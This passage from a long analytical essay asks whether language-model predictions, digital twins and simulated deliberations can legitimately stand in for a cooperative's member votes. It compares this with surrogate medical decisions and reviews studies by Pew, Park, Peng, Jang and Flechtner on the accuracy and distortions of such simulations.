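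A defender of prediction can reply that small decisions offer little practice of this kind. That is plainly true of the dripping taps. But Tocqueville thought that people learn to govern themselves in great matters by first doing so in small ones, so the reply is weaker against Cosmos Institute than against Lazar and Manuali. A better answer is that members can get practice without deciding everything. Even the Athenian Assembly met on only about one day in nine. The cooperative's members could decide nine of the ninety doubtful requests at each quarterly meeting, which would take an hour and a half at ten minutes each.

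### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the system refuses the oxygen machine, again predicting correctly. The man who needs it asks the manager why, and she says the members would have refused. He asks a member, who says she never voted on it. Leike concedes that nobody is to blame for a bad simulated verdict. Nobody is responsible for explaining a correct one either. Lazar and Manuali make the related point that a language model, unlike a person, cannot answer for writing a misleading summary of public opinion.

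Permission in advance only partly solves this. The members who voted for the system are responsible for adopting it, but they never considered this man's case. The board could solve the problem by issuing each doubtful verdict as its own decision and giving its reasons. The man would then have someone to argue with and perhaps vote out, but the authority would come from the board, and the prediction would only be advice.

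For chatbots, a defender of prediction can point out that the realistic alternative is often a decision by company staff, whom the public did not choose. Lazar and Manuali do not make this comparison, which weakens some of the objections. By Lafont's test, an accurate model of public opinion is better than the staff's judgement, because users have more reason to expect its decisions to match their own. Users also lose no practice in governing themselves, since they had none. Dworkin's objection still applies, because the public has agreed to neither arrangement. Using a model may also make the problem of responsibility worse. Journalists and courts can question a company about a rule its employees wrote, but the company could deflect their questions by saying that a model of the public chose the rule. The comparison is weak in the case of the cooperative, because its members can appoint the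 manager and elect the board themselves.

### Patients who cannot be asked

Medicine has faced a similar question for decades. When a patient can't make decisions, doctors usually ask relatives to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined emergencies while a relative or other chosen representative guessed their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the guesses were right about 68% of the time. Representatives the patients had picked did no better than next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median accuracy of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%.

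Shalowitz and colleagues compared the relatives with a simple rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that the patient would refuse it otherwise. The rule used no information about the individual patient, yet on the scenarios where they could test both, it was right 78.5% of the time, and relatives who had known the patient for years were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are probably too high, because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

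More recent proposals use information about the individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposes a language model trained on a patient's own emails, medical records and other writing. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related prototype, which uses other machine-learning methods, predicted preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. The prototype's developers judged this to be at least as accurate as relatives typically are. Two of them are ethicists who had earlier doubted that anyone would soon solve the technical problems of the language-model version.

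So for patients, as for the cooperative's manager, the human alternative is also a guess, and not a very good one. Whether a better guess respects the patient's autonomy is a separate dispute. The 2024 proposal describes one way of respecting autonomy as giving patients the treatment they would choose. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, denies that the two are the same and would justify predictors by other benefits, such as relieving relatives of a burden. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, traces the disagreement to two meanings of autonomy. If autonomy means that people make their own decisions, neither a prediction nor a relative can provide it, but a good prediction helps if autonomy means that decisions fit a person's values.

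Some critics also object to how the model reaches its answer. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects to predictions from age, race or income, arguing that a patient's own values should guide the treatment. The same objection would apply to a persona agent that casts a member's vote based on the fact that she is a retired nurse.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out the order of priority widely accepted in medical ethics. What the patient has said beforehand comes first, ideally written down as an advance directive. Without that, the relatives decide by what they presume the patient would want, or, if they have no basis for presuming, by what would be best for the patient. A model's output is a presumption, so even a highly accurate one ranks below a directive. This is partly because a directive is better evidence, but also because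 directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary", as the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock put it. A patient makes a decision by writing one, whereas a prediction only estimates what the decision would have been. A group also makes a decision by voting, and this is perhaps the clearest way to state what a predicted verdict lacks.

The reply from advance permission also works here. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could state in their directives whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. A patient who chose the predictor would have made a real decision about how to settle the matter, as the cooperative's members would by voting in spring.

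### A group that can still be asked

Earp and colleagues defend predictors mainly by comparing them with current practice. Many patients leave no instructions despite decades of campaigns, relatives often guess wrongly, and some patients have no relatives. Earp and colleagues would use a predictor alongside the family and doctors, who would stay responsible for the decision. The experienced relatives interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* mostly accepted the idea (21 of 26), but they wanted to control how doctors used it.

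Much of this defence depends on the patient being unable to answer, whereas the cooperative's members can answer if somebody gives them the question and a few days. Medicine's own order of priority puts the patient's answer first, so a doctor who could safely wake the patient and ask should not consult a model instead. The cooperative resembles the unconscious patient only when it can't reach enough members before somebody needs an answer, as might happen if the woman's operation were tomorrow.

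A patient's treatment also chiefly concerns the patient, so an accurate prediction gives the person most affected what he would have chosen. Using even an accurate prediction of the cooperative's verdict binds some people to a decision they would have voted against.

Prediction is safer for a group than for a patient in one respect. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that doctors often cannot find out whether they predicted correctly, because the patient may die, or may recover with different views. The cooperative can put a sample of predicted verdicts to a real vote at its next meeting and withdraw its permission if too many are wrong.

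## How well models predict what people now think

Counting predicted votes, simulating a meeting and drafting a joint statement all start from a guess about what people think before they discuss the question. Researchers can check this guess fairly easily by asking the people and the model the same questions.

For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the American polling organisation Pew Research Center built digital twins of members of its panel of randomly selected US adults. It used three surveys from January, March and April 2026, with nearly 300 questions in all, and built 6,700 twins for the first survey, 3,398 for the second and 4,981 for the third.

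Few cooperatives know as much about their members as Pew Research Center knew about these panelists. Each twin was a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a profile of one person. The profile included facts such as the person's age, income, county, religious attendance and recent votes, along with 71 items from a 2025 survey on political values, such as whether most people can be trusted. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read the profile in the role of a social scientist and added observations that the person had not made. The twin then answered the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view, and in Spanish if the panelist had done so.

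The twins' results differed from the panelists' by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of the questions. Pew conducts surveys of people, so it has a stake in this result, though it also lists the questions that the twins got nearly right. It ran Opus 4.6 at a low reasoning setting, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Pew also notes that researchers generally get closer by asking a model for the group's percentages directly, but it chose twins because they show where the predictions go wrong.

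### Old opinions and missing ones

Some of the errors arose because events had changed people's views. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that the twins estimated approval of President Trump at 46% in both January and April, while approval among the panelists was 37% and then 34%. Pew had last measured approval as high as the twins' estimate in February 2025. Most of the decline since then was among Republicans, whose approval the twins overestimated by up to 19 points. A model could make the same error for a cooperative if members turned against sublets after one noisy subtenant and the model's records predated the change.

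More than 120 of the questions had appeared in earlier Pew surveys, but the average error on these was also 12 points. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that one of their systems came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published their report, sells surveys of real people. The findings conflict on familiar questions, but neither is encouraging for a cooperative, whose doubtful requests are nearly all about things no pollster has ever asked about.

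The twins also gave too narrow a range of answers. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, while every answer was chosen by at least one panelist. Asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, 98% of the twins answered "some days" or "rarely", while 30% of real Americans gave one of the other answers. In a vote on the beehive, predictions this narrow would leave out the views of someone like the member with a dangerous allergy to stings.

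The twins were also too well informed. Only 52% of the panelists could pick out a right that the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 98% of the twins. When a survey offered "not sure" as an answer, people chose it about four times as often as their twins did.

### Groups drawn too far apart

The average error was 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults, the largest among the parties and racial groups that Pew Research Center compared. It was 13.6 for Democrats, 12.5 for white adults and 11.9 for college graduates. (Each party includes people who lean towards it.) The twins' predictions were also poor for people who seldom use the internet.

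The error for the whole population, 12.4 points, was smaller than the error for either party. This can happen when a model's errors about two groups are in opposite directions and partly cancel in the total. When an opinion was common in one group, the twins often predicted that almost everybody in that group held it.

| Question | Panelists | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | Hispanic adults 42%, others 25% | Hispanic adults 97%, others 22% |
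| Billionaires are bad for the country | Democrats 45%, Republicans 14% | Democrats 86%, Republicans 9% |
| Favourable view of Israel | Republicans 58%, Democrats 17% | Republicans 95%, Democrats 22% |

Hispanic adults and everyone else actually differ by 17 points on the World Cup, but the twins predicted a gap of 75 points. If the cooperative's board read a forecast that exaggerated differences this much, it might conclude that retired members and young families could never agree about noise, when they differ only a little.

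The errors depended on the model. Pew also ran twins on GPT-5.1 for a subset of the questions, and these made Americans' opinions look more extreme than they are, while the twins on Opus 4.6 made them look too moderate. The two models also did well on different questions from the January survey. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points on Trump's approval, which Opus 4.6 overstated by 9 points, and on whether immigration officers may cover their faces at work, where Opus 4.6 was 21 points too low. On other questions only Opus 4.6 came that close, and nobody could have known beforehand which model to trust on which question.

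### Twins built from 500 answers

Pew's figures compare percentages for whole groups. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares individual people with their digital twins. It draws on existing records of about 2,000 Americans, who had each answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices, taking nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 took part. Their twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The researchers then compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a certain article.

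They measured accuracy as

1 − (average distance between person and twin) / (length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the answers are 1 step apart on a scale 6 steps long, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Another measure was the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell in step with the people's, and a correlation of 0 would mean that there was no such relation.

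| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers did not reliably improve accuracy over 14 facts such as age, income and party. They did raise the correlation, but only to about that between height and intelligence.

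Peng and colleagues give an example of how twins can get better at ranking people without their answers getting more accurate. Two people of similar background rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographic facts might both answer 3, which is one step off each time. Twins given the full records might answer 3 and 5, which is still one step off each time but puts the two people in the right order. This would help a cooperative that wants to know which neighbours to warn about a treadmill. It helps much less with counting votes, because if every twin is one step too tolerant, some members who would vote no will be counted as yes.

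The twins' estimate of the group's average answer was off by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten real people would do roughly as well. The cooperative could telephone that many members in an evening. The comparison with ten people still overstates the twins' accuracy, because the calculation squares the average miss and so gives too little weight to the largest ones.

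The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on the records, but the highest correlation from any set-up was 0.232. They then fitted ordinary machine-learning software to real answers to the new questions. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation for the remaining people stayed below 0.29. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be that answers to 500 general questions contain rather little information about how someone will answer the next one. The twins still have an advantage for the cooperative, which has only 100 members, because the software needed real answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation.

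### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the errors. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, the answers of a twin given a person's full record differed by 0.175 of the scale from those of a model given no information about the person, and by 0.252 from the person's own.

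The second is stereotyping. The twins with full records were closest to the twins that had only demographic facts, at a distance of 0.132. Even with hundreds of answers from a retired nurse, the model seems to have relied mostly on her being a retired woman.

Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Accuracy had also been higher for people with more education in the Brazilian test.

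The fourth distortion is ideological, though not consistently left or right. Compared with the answers of the people they modeled, the twins' answers more readily described others as fair and trustworthy and supported paying taxes for everyone's health care. They were also more favorable to technology, accepting hiring by algorithm more readily and rating targeted advertising as less intrusive. If a cooperative polled its members' twins on whether software should settle its requests, the result might therefore be a yes that the members would not have given.

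The last is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, and they avoided some common errors of judgement. But they strongly showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with an option someone has chosen for them, in a famous experiment and not in a new one. The famous experiment was probably in the model's training data. This is a reason to distrust any test of prediction that uses well-known surveys, including some of the tests with more encouraging results.

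### Two-hour interviews

The most hopeful result came earlier, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt and had the model answer as that person. The main test was 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

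The agents got 68.85% of the answers right. When the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, people repeated their own answers only 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85% accuracy the agents became known for, which the researchers call normalized accuracy. The correction is sensible because a model can't be expected to predict a person better than she predicts herself. But it doesn't show how much of the score comes from knowing the person, since a model can get many answers right by guessing what most people say.

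A later revision of the paper, with a new title and with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model, allows that comparison.

| Method | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic facts were almost useless for these predictions. The interview closed half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers, and the interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds. The interview need not take two hours, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered the interview-based score only to 67.1%.

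Peng and colleagues doubted the 2024 result partly because outsiders could not see the interviews to check how far they overlapped with the test questions. For the revision, Park and colleagues compared every interview question with every survey question and removed 27 survey items that were too similar. Even so, the interviews contain direct answers to about one in ten of the remaining items, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The overlap is legitimate, but it means an interview helps most when it covers what the model will later have to predict. A cooperative would therefore do better to ask its members about noise, strangers and animals than to record their life stories.

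The two groups also calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues' first version compared a person's answers with the agent's across many questions. An agent can do well on that measure by predicting what nearly everyone would say, such as that they want a working lift and don't want rats. Peng and colleagues compared people's answers with their agents' across many people, one question at a time, which is closer to what one needs to know before a vote.

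Park and colleagues looked for the five distortions in their own data and found several of them in twins built from demographic facts. Using the richer records roughly halved most of the distortions the team could measure. Answers from the richer twins varied 87% as much as people's, up from 70% for the demographic twins, and the richer twins now agreed more often with their own person (73%) than with a model that knew nothing about that person (64%). Hyper-rationality did not improve. In games for real money, no twin predicted people's choices better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice.

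The twins look considerably better in one study than in the other. The newer model may explain part of this, but the difference in questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a general survey from other general material, including the rest of that survey, whereas Peng and colleagues chose subjects that were often far from anything in the records. Park and two of his team have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

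### Members, shares and winners

Park and colleagues warn that a simulation can predict individuals well and still misrepresent the group. A prediction of a vote can be accurate in three ways, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. Individual accuracy is the share of members whose votes the model gets right. Accuracy of the average is how close the predicted level of support is to the real one. Verdict accuracy depends only on whether the model predicts the right winner.

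Suppose a share s of the members supports a proposal. The model mistakes some supporters for opponents, who make up a share m of all members, and some opponents for supporters, who make up a share k. Then

individual accuracy = 1 − m − k

predicted support = s − m + k

As in the beehive vote, mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, so the verdict changes only if the difference between m and k moves predicted support across one half. Here are four cases for the cooperative's 100 members.

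| Real vote | Supporters mistaken for opponents | Opponents mistaken for supporters | Members right | Predicted vote | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 to 43 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 57 to 43 | Right |
| 57 to 43 | 8 | 0 | 92 | 49 to 51 | Wrong |
| 80 to 20 | 8 | 0 | 92 | 72 to 28 | Right |
| 80 to 20 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 55 to 45 | Right |

In the second case the model predicts 92 out of 100 members correctly but still gets the result wrong. If the real vote is 57 to 43, a shared error of 7 points against the majority produces a tie, and a larger one reverses the verdict. If the real vote is 80 to 20, only an error of more than 30 points against the majority would reverse it. An error in favour of the majority never changes the winner.

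Twins with Pew's average error of 12 points could still get a vote closer than 62 to 38 right, because some errors favour the majority. The 12 points may also differ from the error in support, which this calculation uses. Pew Research Center calls its measure the "question-level average absolute error", which presumably means the gap between panelists and twins averaged over all the answers to a question. With two answers, this is the same as the error in support, because if "yes" is 12 points too high, "no" is 12 points too low, but many of Pew's questions had more than two answers.

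On abortion, for example, the panelists could say it should be legal in all cases, legal in most, illegal in most or illegal in all. The twins missed the four percentages by 10, 12, 9 and 11 points, an average of 10.5. They gave too many moderate answers and too few extreme ones, but the overall split was nearly right. They put support for legal abortion in all or most cases at 62%, when it was really 60%. On how well the phrase "keeps his promises" describes Trump, the four misses averaged 24 points, and the twins got the majority view wrong. They predicted that 53% would say "very well" or "fairly well", when only 38% did.

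The error in support for a single position is therefore the figure to use. Pew's results include both harmless errors and harmful ones.

| Position | Panelists | Twins | Error | Same side of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration officers may cover their faces | 38% | 17% | −21 | Yes |
| People may film immigration officers | 74% | 86% | +12 | Yes |
| Approve of Trump (April) | 34% | 46% | +12 | Yes |
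| Trump keeps his promises | 38% | 53% | +15 | No |
| The war will leave Iranians worse off | 36% | 55% | +19 | No |

The 15-point error on Trump's promises would have changed the result of a vote, though the largest error in the table would not have. Independent errors would hardly ever reverse a majority among thousands of twins, so many of the twins must have been wrong in the same direction.

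The manager of the cooperative also has a practical difficulty, because she sees only the predicted vote and twins tend to exaggerate agreement. If the model forecasts 80 to 20, she may have less than the 30 points to spare that the forecast suggests. Pew's twins forecast that 88% of Americans would say India had been getting stronger in recent years, but the real figure was 30%.

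## Whether simulated deliberation ends where real deliberation does

A simulated deliberation can represent the members' initial opinions accurately and still reach a different verdict than they would. In the hospital case, the simulated members must also change their minds when the real ones would, and for similar reasons, because a simulation that gets one verdict right by luck will probably get the next one wrong.

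Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found early evidence that simulated debates may unfold differently from real ones. They had persona agents debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. One agent played a Republican, another played a Democrat, and a third was told only that it was American, so its answers showed the language model's default opinion. The two partisans moved towards that default during the debate, even when the third agent was absent. Two Republican agents talking to each other also became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to harden one another's views. When the researchers trained the model to have a different political slant, agents with unchanged descriptions drifted towards it. Those models are long out of date, but later researchers have used the same debate format with current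 ones.

### 640 invented Koreans

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues first checked the simulated citizens' starting opinions. They took 640 fictional Koreans from a public collection of personas, four for every combination of sex, age group, education and region, and had a language model play each one. These agents chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. One question was whether the state should help families with housing by relaxing the income limits on loans or by reserving more homes for them.

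With OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, the agents missed the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points per question. With five other models, the average miss ranged from 23 to 31 points. The agents were also no better than chance at predicting which of two groups favoured a position more. In 110 comparisons, GPT-6-sol's agents got the direction right 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference ten times.

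The agents also differed too little within a demographic group. In a version with the surveys' original lists of options, two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time. Two real respondents who shared those traits did so 4% to 8% of the time.

The researchers then removed the personal details step by step.

| What the model knew | Average gap from the surveys | Prefer relaxing the loan limits |
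|---|---|---|
| Four demographic facts and a life story | 31 points | 98% |
| Four demographic facts | 30 points | 97% |
| "A South Korean citizen" | 39 points | 50% |
| Nothing | 41 points | 49% |
| (Real respondents) | | 53% |

The demographic facts helped on average, though on housing they turned a nearly correct answer into a badly wrong one. The invented life stories added nothing. Leike's written backgrounds might still help, since real people would write them about their own convictions.

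### Debates and sealed monologues

Jang and colleagues next put the agents in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. Before the debate and after each round, the agents privately chose a side again. Across the six models, 41% to 50% of agents had changed sides by the end.

This looks like deliberation, so the researchers ran a control. In this "sealed monologue", the same agents spoke the same number of times, but each could see only its own earlier statements. The table shows how many of the six agents, on average, ended on the named position. In every room, three agents held that position at the start.

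| Position (GPT-6-sol) | After the debate | After the monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Flood and heat protection before renewable energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Solar and wind technology before recycling | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| More childcare before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax relief before cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
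| Looser loan limits before reserved homes | 5.70 | 5.55 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between debate and monologue was too small to matter, well under one agent per room. Other speakers had some influence in individual rooms. For GPT-6-sol, this influence amounted to about a third of an agent per room beyond the ordinary variation between two runs, mostly on the question about penalties. But on most questions, the agents reached the same lopsided majority whether they debated or spoke alone.

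Speaking seems to matter more than listening. When agents answered the question again without speaking, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the groups stayed close to an even split. Even unanimous groups sometimes changed their positions. With GPT-6-luna, a related model, groups in which all six agents initially preferred a better school curriculum ended with all six preferring more childcare. Real committees seldom switch from unanimous support for one option to unanimous support for the other.

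This weakens the cooperative's main reason to simulate a meeting. If the simulated members would consent to the sublet without hearing anyone else, the simulation does not predict the effect of the woman's explanation.

One line in the first-round prompt reminding agents which side they had chosen could also keep almost all of them from changing sides. With the reminder, the share who changed sides fell from 48% to zero for GPT-6-sol and to 15% or less for the other models. The same six simulated neighbours could therefore produce a landslide or a three-three deadlock, depending on whether the prompt included the reminder.

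A board that read the transcripts would have trouble noticing when the exchange had no effect. Jang and colleagues had two other language models score the discussions on scales that political scientists use for real ones. Discussions in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as the others for giving reasons, showing respect and responding to earlier speakers. The scores are rough, since two human readers agreed only weakly about the quality of the reasons. Still, they cast doubt on Leike's hope that people could find out where a simulated minipublic went wrong by reading its discussion.

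### The Shin-Kori replay

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A panel of 471 citizens answered a survey before receiving any information, again after presentations and study materials, and finally after a three-day session. Among those who chose a side, support for resuming construction went from 57.0% to 59.3% and then 59.2%.

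Jang and colleagues repeated the poll with 498 agents built from real respondents to the first survey. They chose respondents to match the panel's mix of sex, age and initial opinion, but told each agent only its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then debated in 83 groups of six. In a separate run, the prompt also included the side each agent's respondent had chosen in the first survey. The table gives the percentage who favored resuming construction among those who chose a side.

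| | At the start | After the summaries | After the debate | After monologues | After a debate with the real side restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
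| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the panel recommended resuming it. Using the panel's first answer as the prediction would have missed the final percentage by 2.2 points, while the best simulated debate missed it by 10.1.

Reminding the agents of their respondents' real opinions produced the right winner in five models, but mainly because the agents took the side they were told to take. Of the agents whose own opinion had differed from the one in the prompt, 88% to 100% ended on the prompt's side, so the simulation added little to the first survey.

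The panel's steady percentages exclude undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming construction rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting it from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation mostly helped undecided people make up their minds. When the researchers let agents say they were undecided, between 11% and 67% did so at the start, depending on the model, and up to 27% did so after the debate.

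The models could have copied the panel's real recommendation, because all six gave it correctly when asked directly. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an invented name for the power station. No model's final result came more than two points closer to the panel's, and three moved further away. The models' ability to recall the outcome evidently did not make the agents reproduce it.

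A further experiment may help explain why the debates resembled monologues. The researchers showed each agent an argument against its current opinion and varied only the stated source. Of GPT-6-sol's agents, 93% switched sides when the argument was presented as their own last statement, 75% when no source was given, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In all six models, arguments attributed to another participant persuaded fewer agents than arguments with no stated source.

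The arguments that models produce may be less of a problem than the simulated listeners. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues found that people who talked with language models tended to shift their opinions in the same direction as participants in real Deliberative Polls. The study used models as conversation partners and measured the opinions of real people.

The Shin-Kori test was arguably harsh on simulation. Each agent was based on only five facts about a person, and two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each were a poor substitute for expert presentations, questions and three days with moderators. Jang and colleagues wrote the summaries themselves, so other wording might have moved the agents differently. Where two groups in the real survey differed by more than five points, the models still identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, perhaps because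 party affiliation is closely tied to views on nuclear power. Richer records would probably improve the agents' starting opinions, as interviews did for Park and colleagues' agents, but it is less clear that they would make agents respond to one another.

The replay is the kind of comparison Leike most wanted, but it covers only one decision, and its six models all read the same two summaries, so their results are not independent.

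### Twelve assemblies and a measure of shared reasoning

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) covers more subjects but looks at how groups reason, not which option wins. It reports 1,980 runs with groups of five agents on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, including climate policy, healthcare and begging. The runs used 11 set-ups of leading models from late 2025, two of which mixed models from different companies. In a third of the runs, the agents answered a survey twice with no discussion in between. In the rest, they held two rounds of discussion between the surveys. Their instructions either simply told them to deliberate or were longer and asked for reasons, respect and attention to other views.

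His main measure is the Deliberative Reason Index. Dryzek and Bächtiger belong to the group of political scientists who developed it, and who found that it rose during deliberation in the vast majority of 19 real forums. Participants rate a list of statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank some policy options. The index measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions, and whether people who differ in one differ equally in the other. It is

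DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

where Cᵢ is person i's ratings of the considerations, Pᵢ is the same person's ranking of the options, and n is the number of pairs of people. The sum runs over all pairs. The symbol ρ stands for rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the items in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

Suppose three members of the cooperative, Ruth, Omar and Lena, discuss the hospital sublet.

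| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Ruth and Lena | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Omar and Lena | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |

The differences add up to 0.6, so the index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.6 = 0.6. That value is fairly high even though Lena opposes the other two, because her different conclusions follow from her different reasons. Now suppose Lena gives in and ranks the options exactly as Ruth does, without changing her mind about any of the considerations. Her correlations on the options become 1.0 with Ruth and 0.5 with Omar, and the differences add up to 3.0. The index falls to −1 even though the three agree more, because their agreement no longer reflects their reasons.

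The index rose by about 0.099 on average in the real assemblies. Among the agents, it rose by about 0.029 with the longer instruction, and the rise with the bare instruction was not reliably different from zero. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. The index fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on a policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. With only 12 topics, these differences between topics are suggestive at best. Automated scoring rated the agents' manners and arguments almost as highly as people's, at 2.94 out of 4 against 2.98.

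Flechtner also measured how far apart the participants were, using the average distance between two people's sets of answers.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Real assemblies | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| Agents, bare instruction | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Agents, longer instruction | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The agents began with about a third of the diversity of the human participants. Even groups that mixed models from different companies began with a diversity of about 9.5, half the human figure. The human participants then moved closer together, while the agents moved slightly apart, with diversity rising by 0.3. The low starting diversity is a stronger finding than this small increase, because agents that already agree have little room to converge. The low starting diversity is also partly a result of the design, since most groups consisted of five copies of one model with identical instructions.

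To meet that objection, Flechtner ran 60 further deliberations on three of the topics. He sorted the real participants' answers into five clusters per topic, turned each cluster into a description of a person's values, and gave each agent one of the five. The starting distance increased to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index still did not rise. During deliberation, the real participants had come to agree more on how to rank the options and, to a lesser extent, on the considerations. The agents came to agree more only on the considerations. In the cooperative, simulated neighbours like these might come to agree that illness and insurance matter, but still rank the options much as before.

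Part of this stubbornness may come from the prompt. Flechtner's second survey showed each agent its previous answers and asked it to update them. In Jang and colleagues' debates, a one-line reminder of an agent's position stopped most changes of mind. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, though one finds that agents change sides too easily and the other that their preferences barely move.

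### Models trained on real discussions

Unlike the models in Leike's plan, none of these agents had learned from recorded deliberations. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing models that have. The researchers recorded 2,788 Americans in 697 groups of four discussing 107 contentious statements, such as the claim that euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated a statement from 1 to 6, chatted for four minutes with each of the other three in turn, and rated it again. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on the messages from most of the groups. They then built digital twins of the people in the remaining groups and had the twins hold the conversations.

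The study measured a group's convergence by how much the standard deviation of its four private ratings fell. The average drop was 0.10 among real people. Among their simulated twins, it was 0.34 with the untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.06 after fine-tuning. Two other small models also improved with training, including on topics that were new to them. In one conversation, a participant who distrusted the mainstream news kept that opinion throughout. The untrained twin said it had changed its mind and went from 1 to 6, while the fine-tuned twin stayed at 1.

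Flechtner's agents diverged slightly, whereas these untrained twins converged too fast, probably because the twins began with the real disagreements of four people and so had differences to give up.

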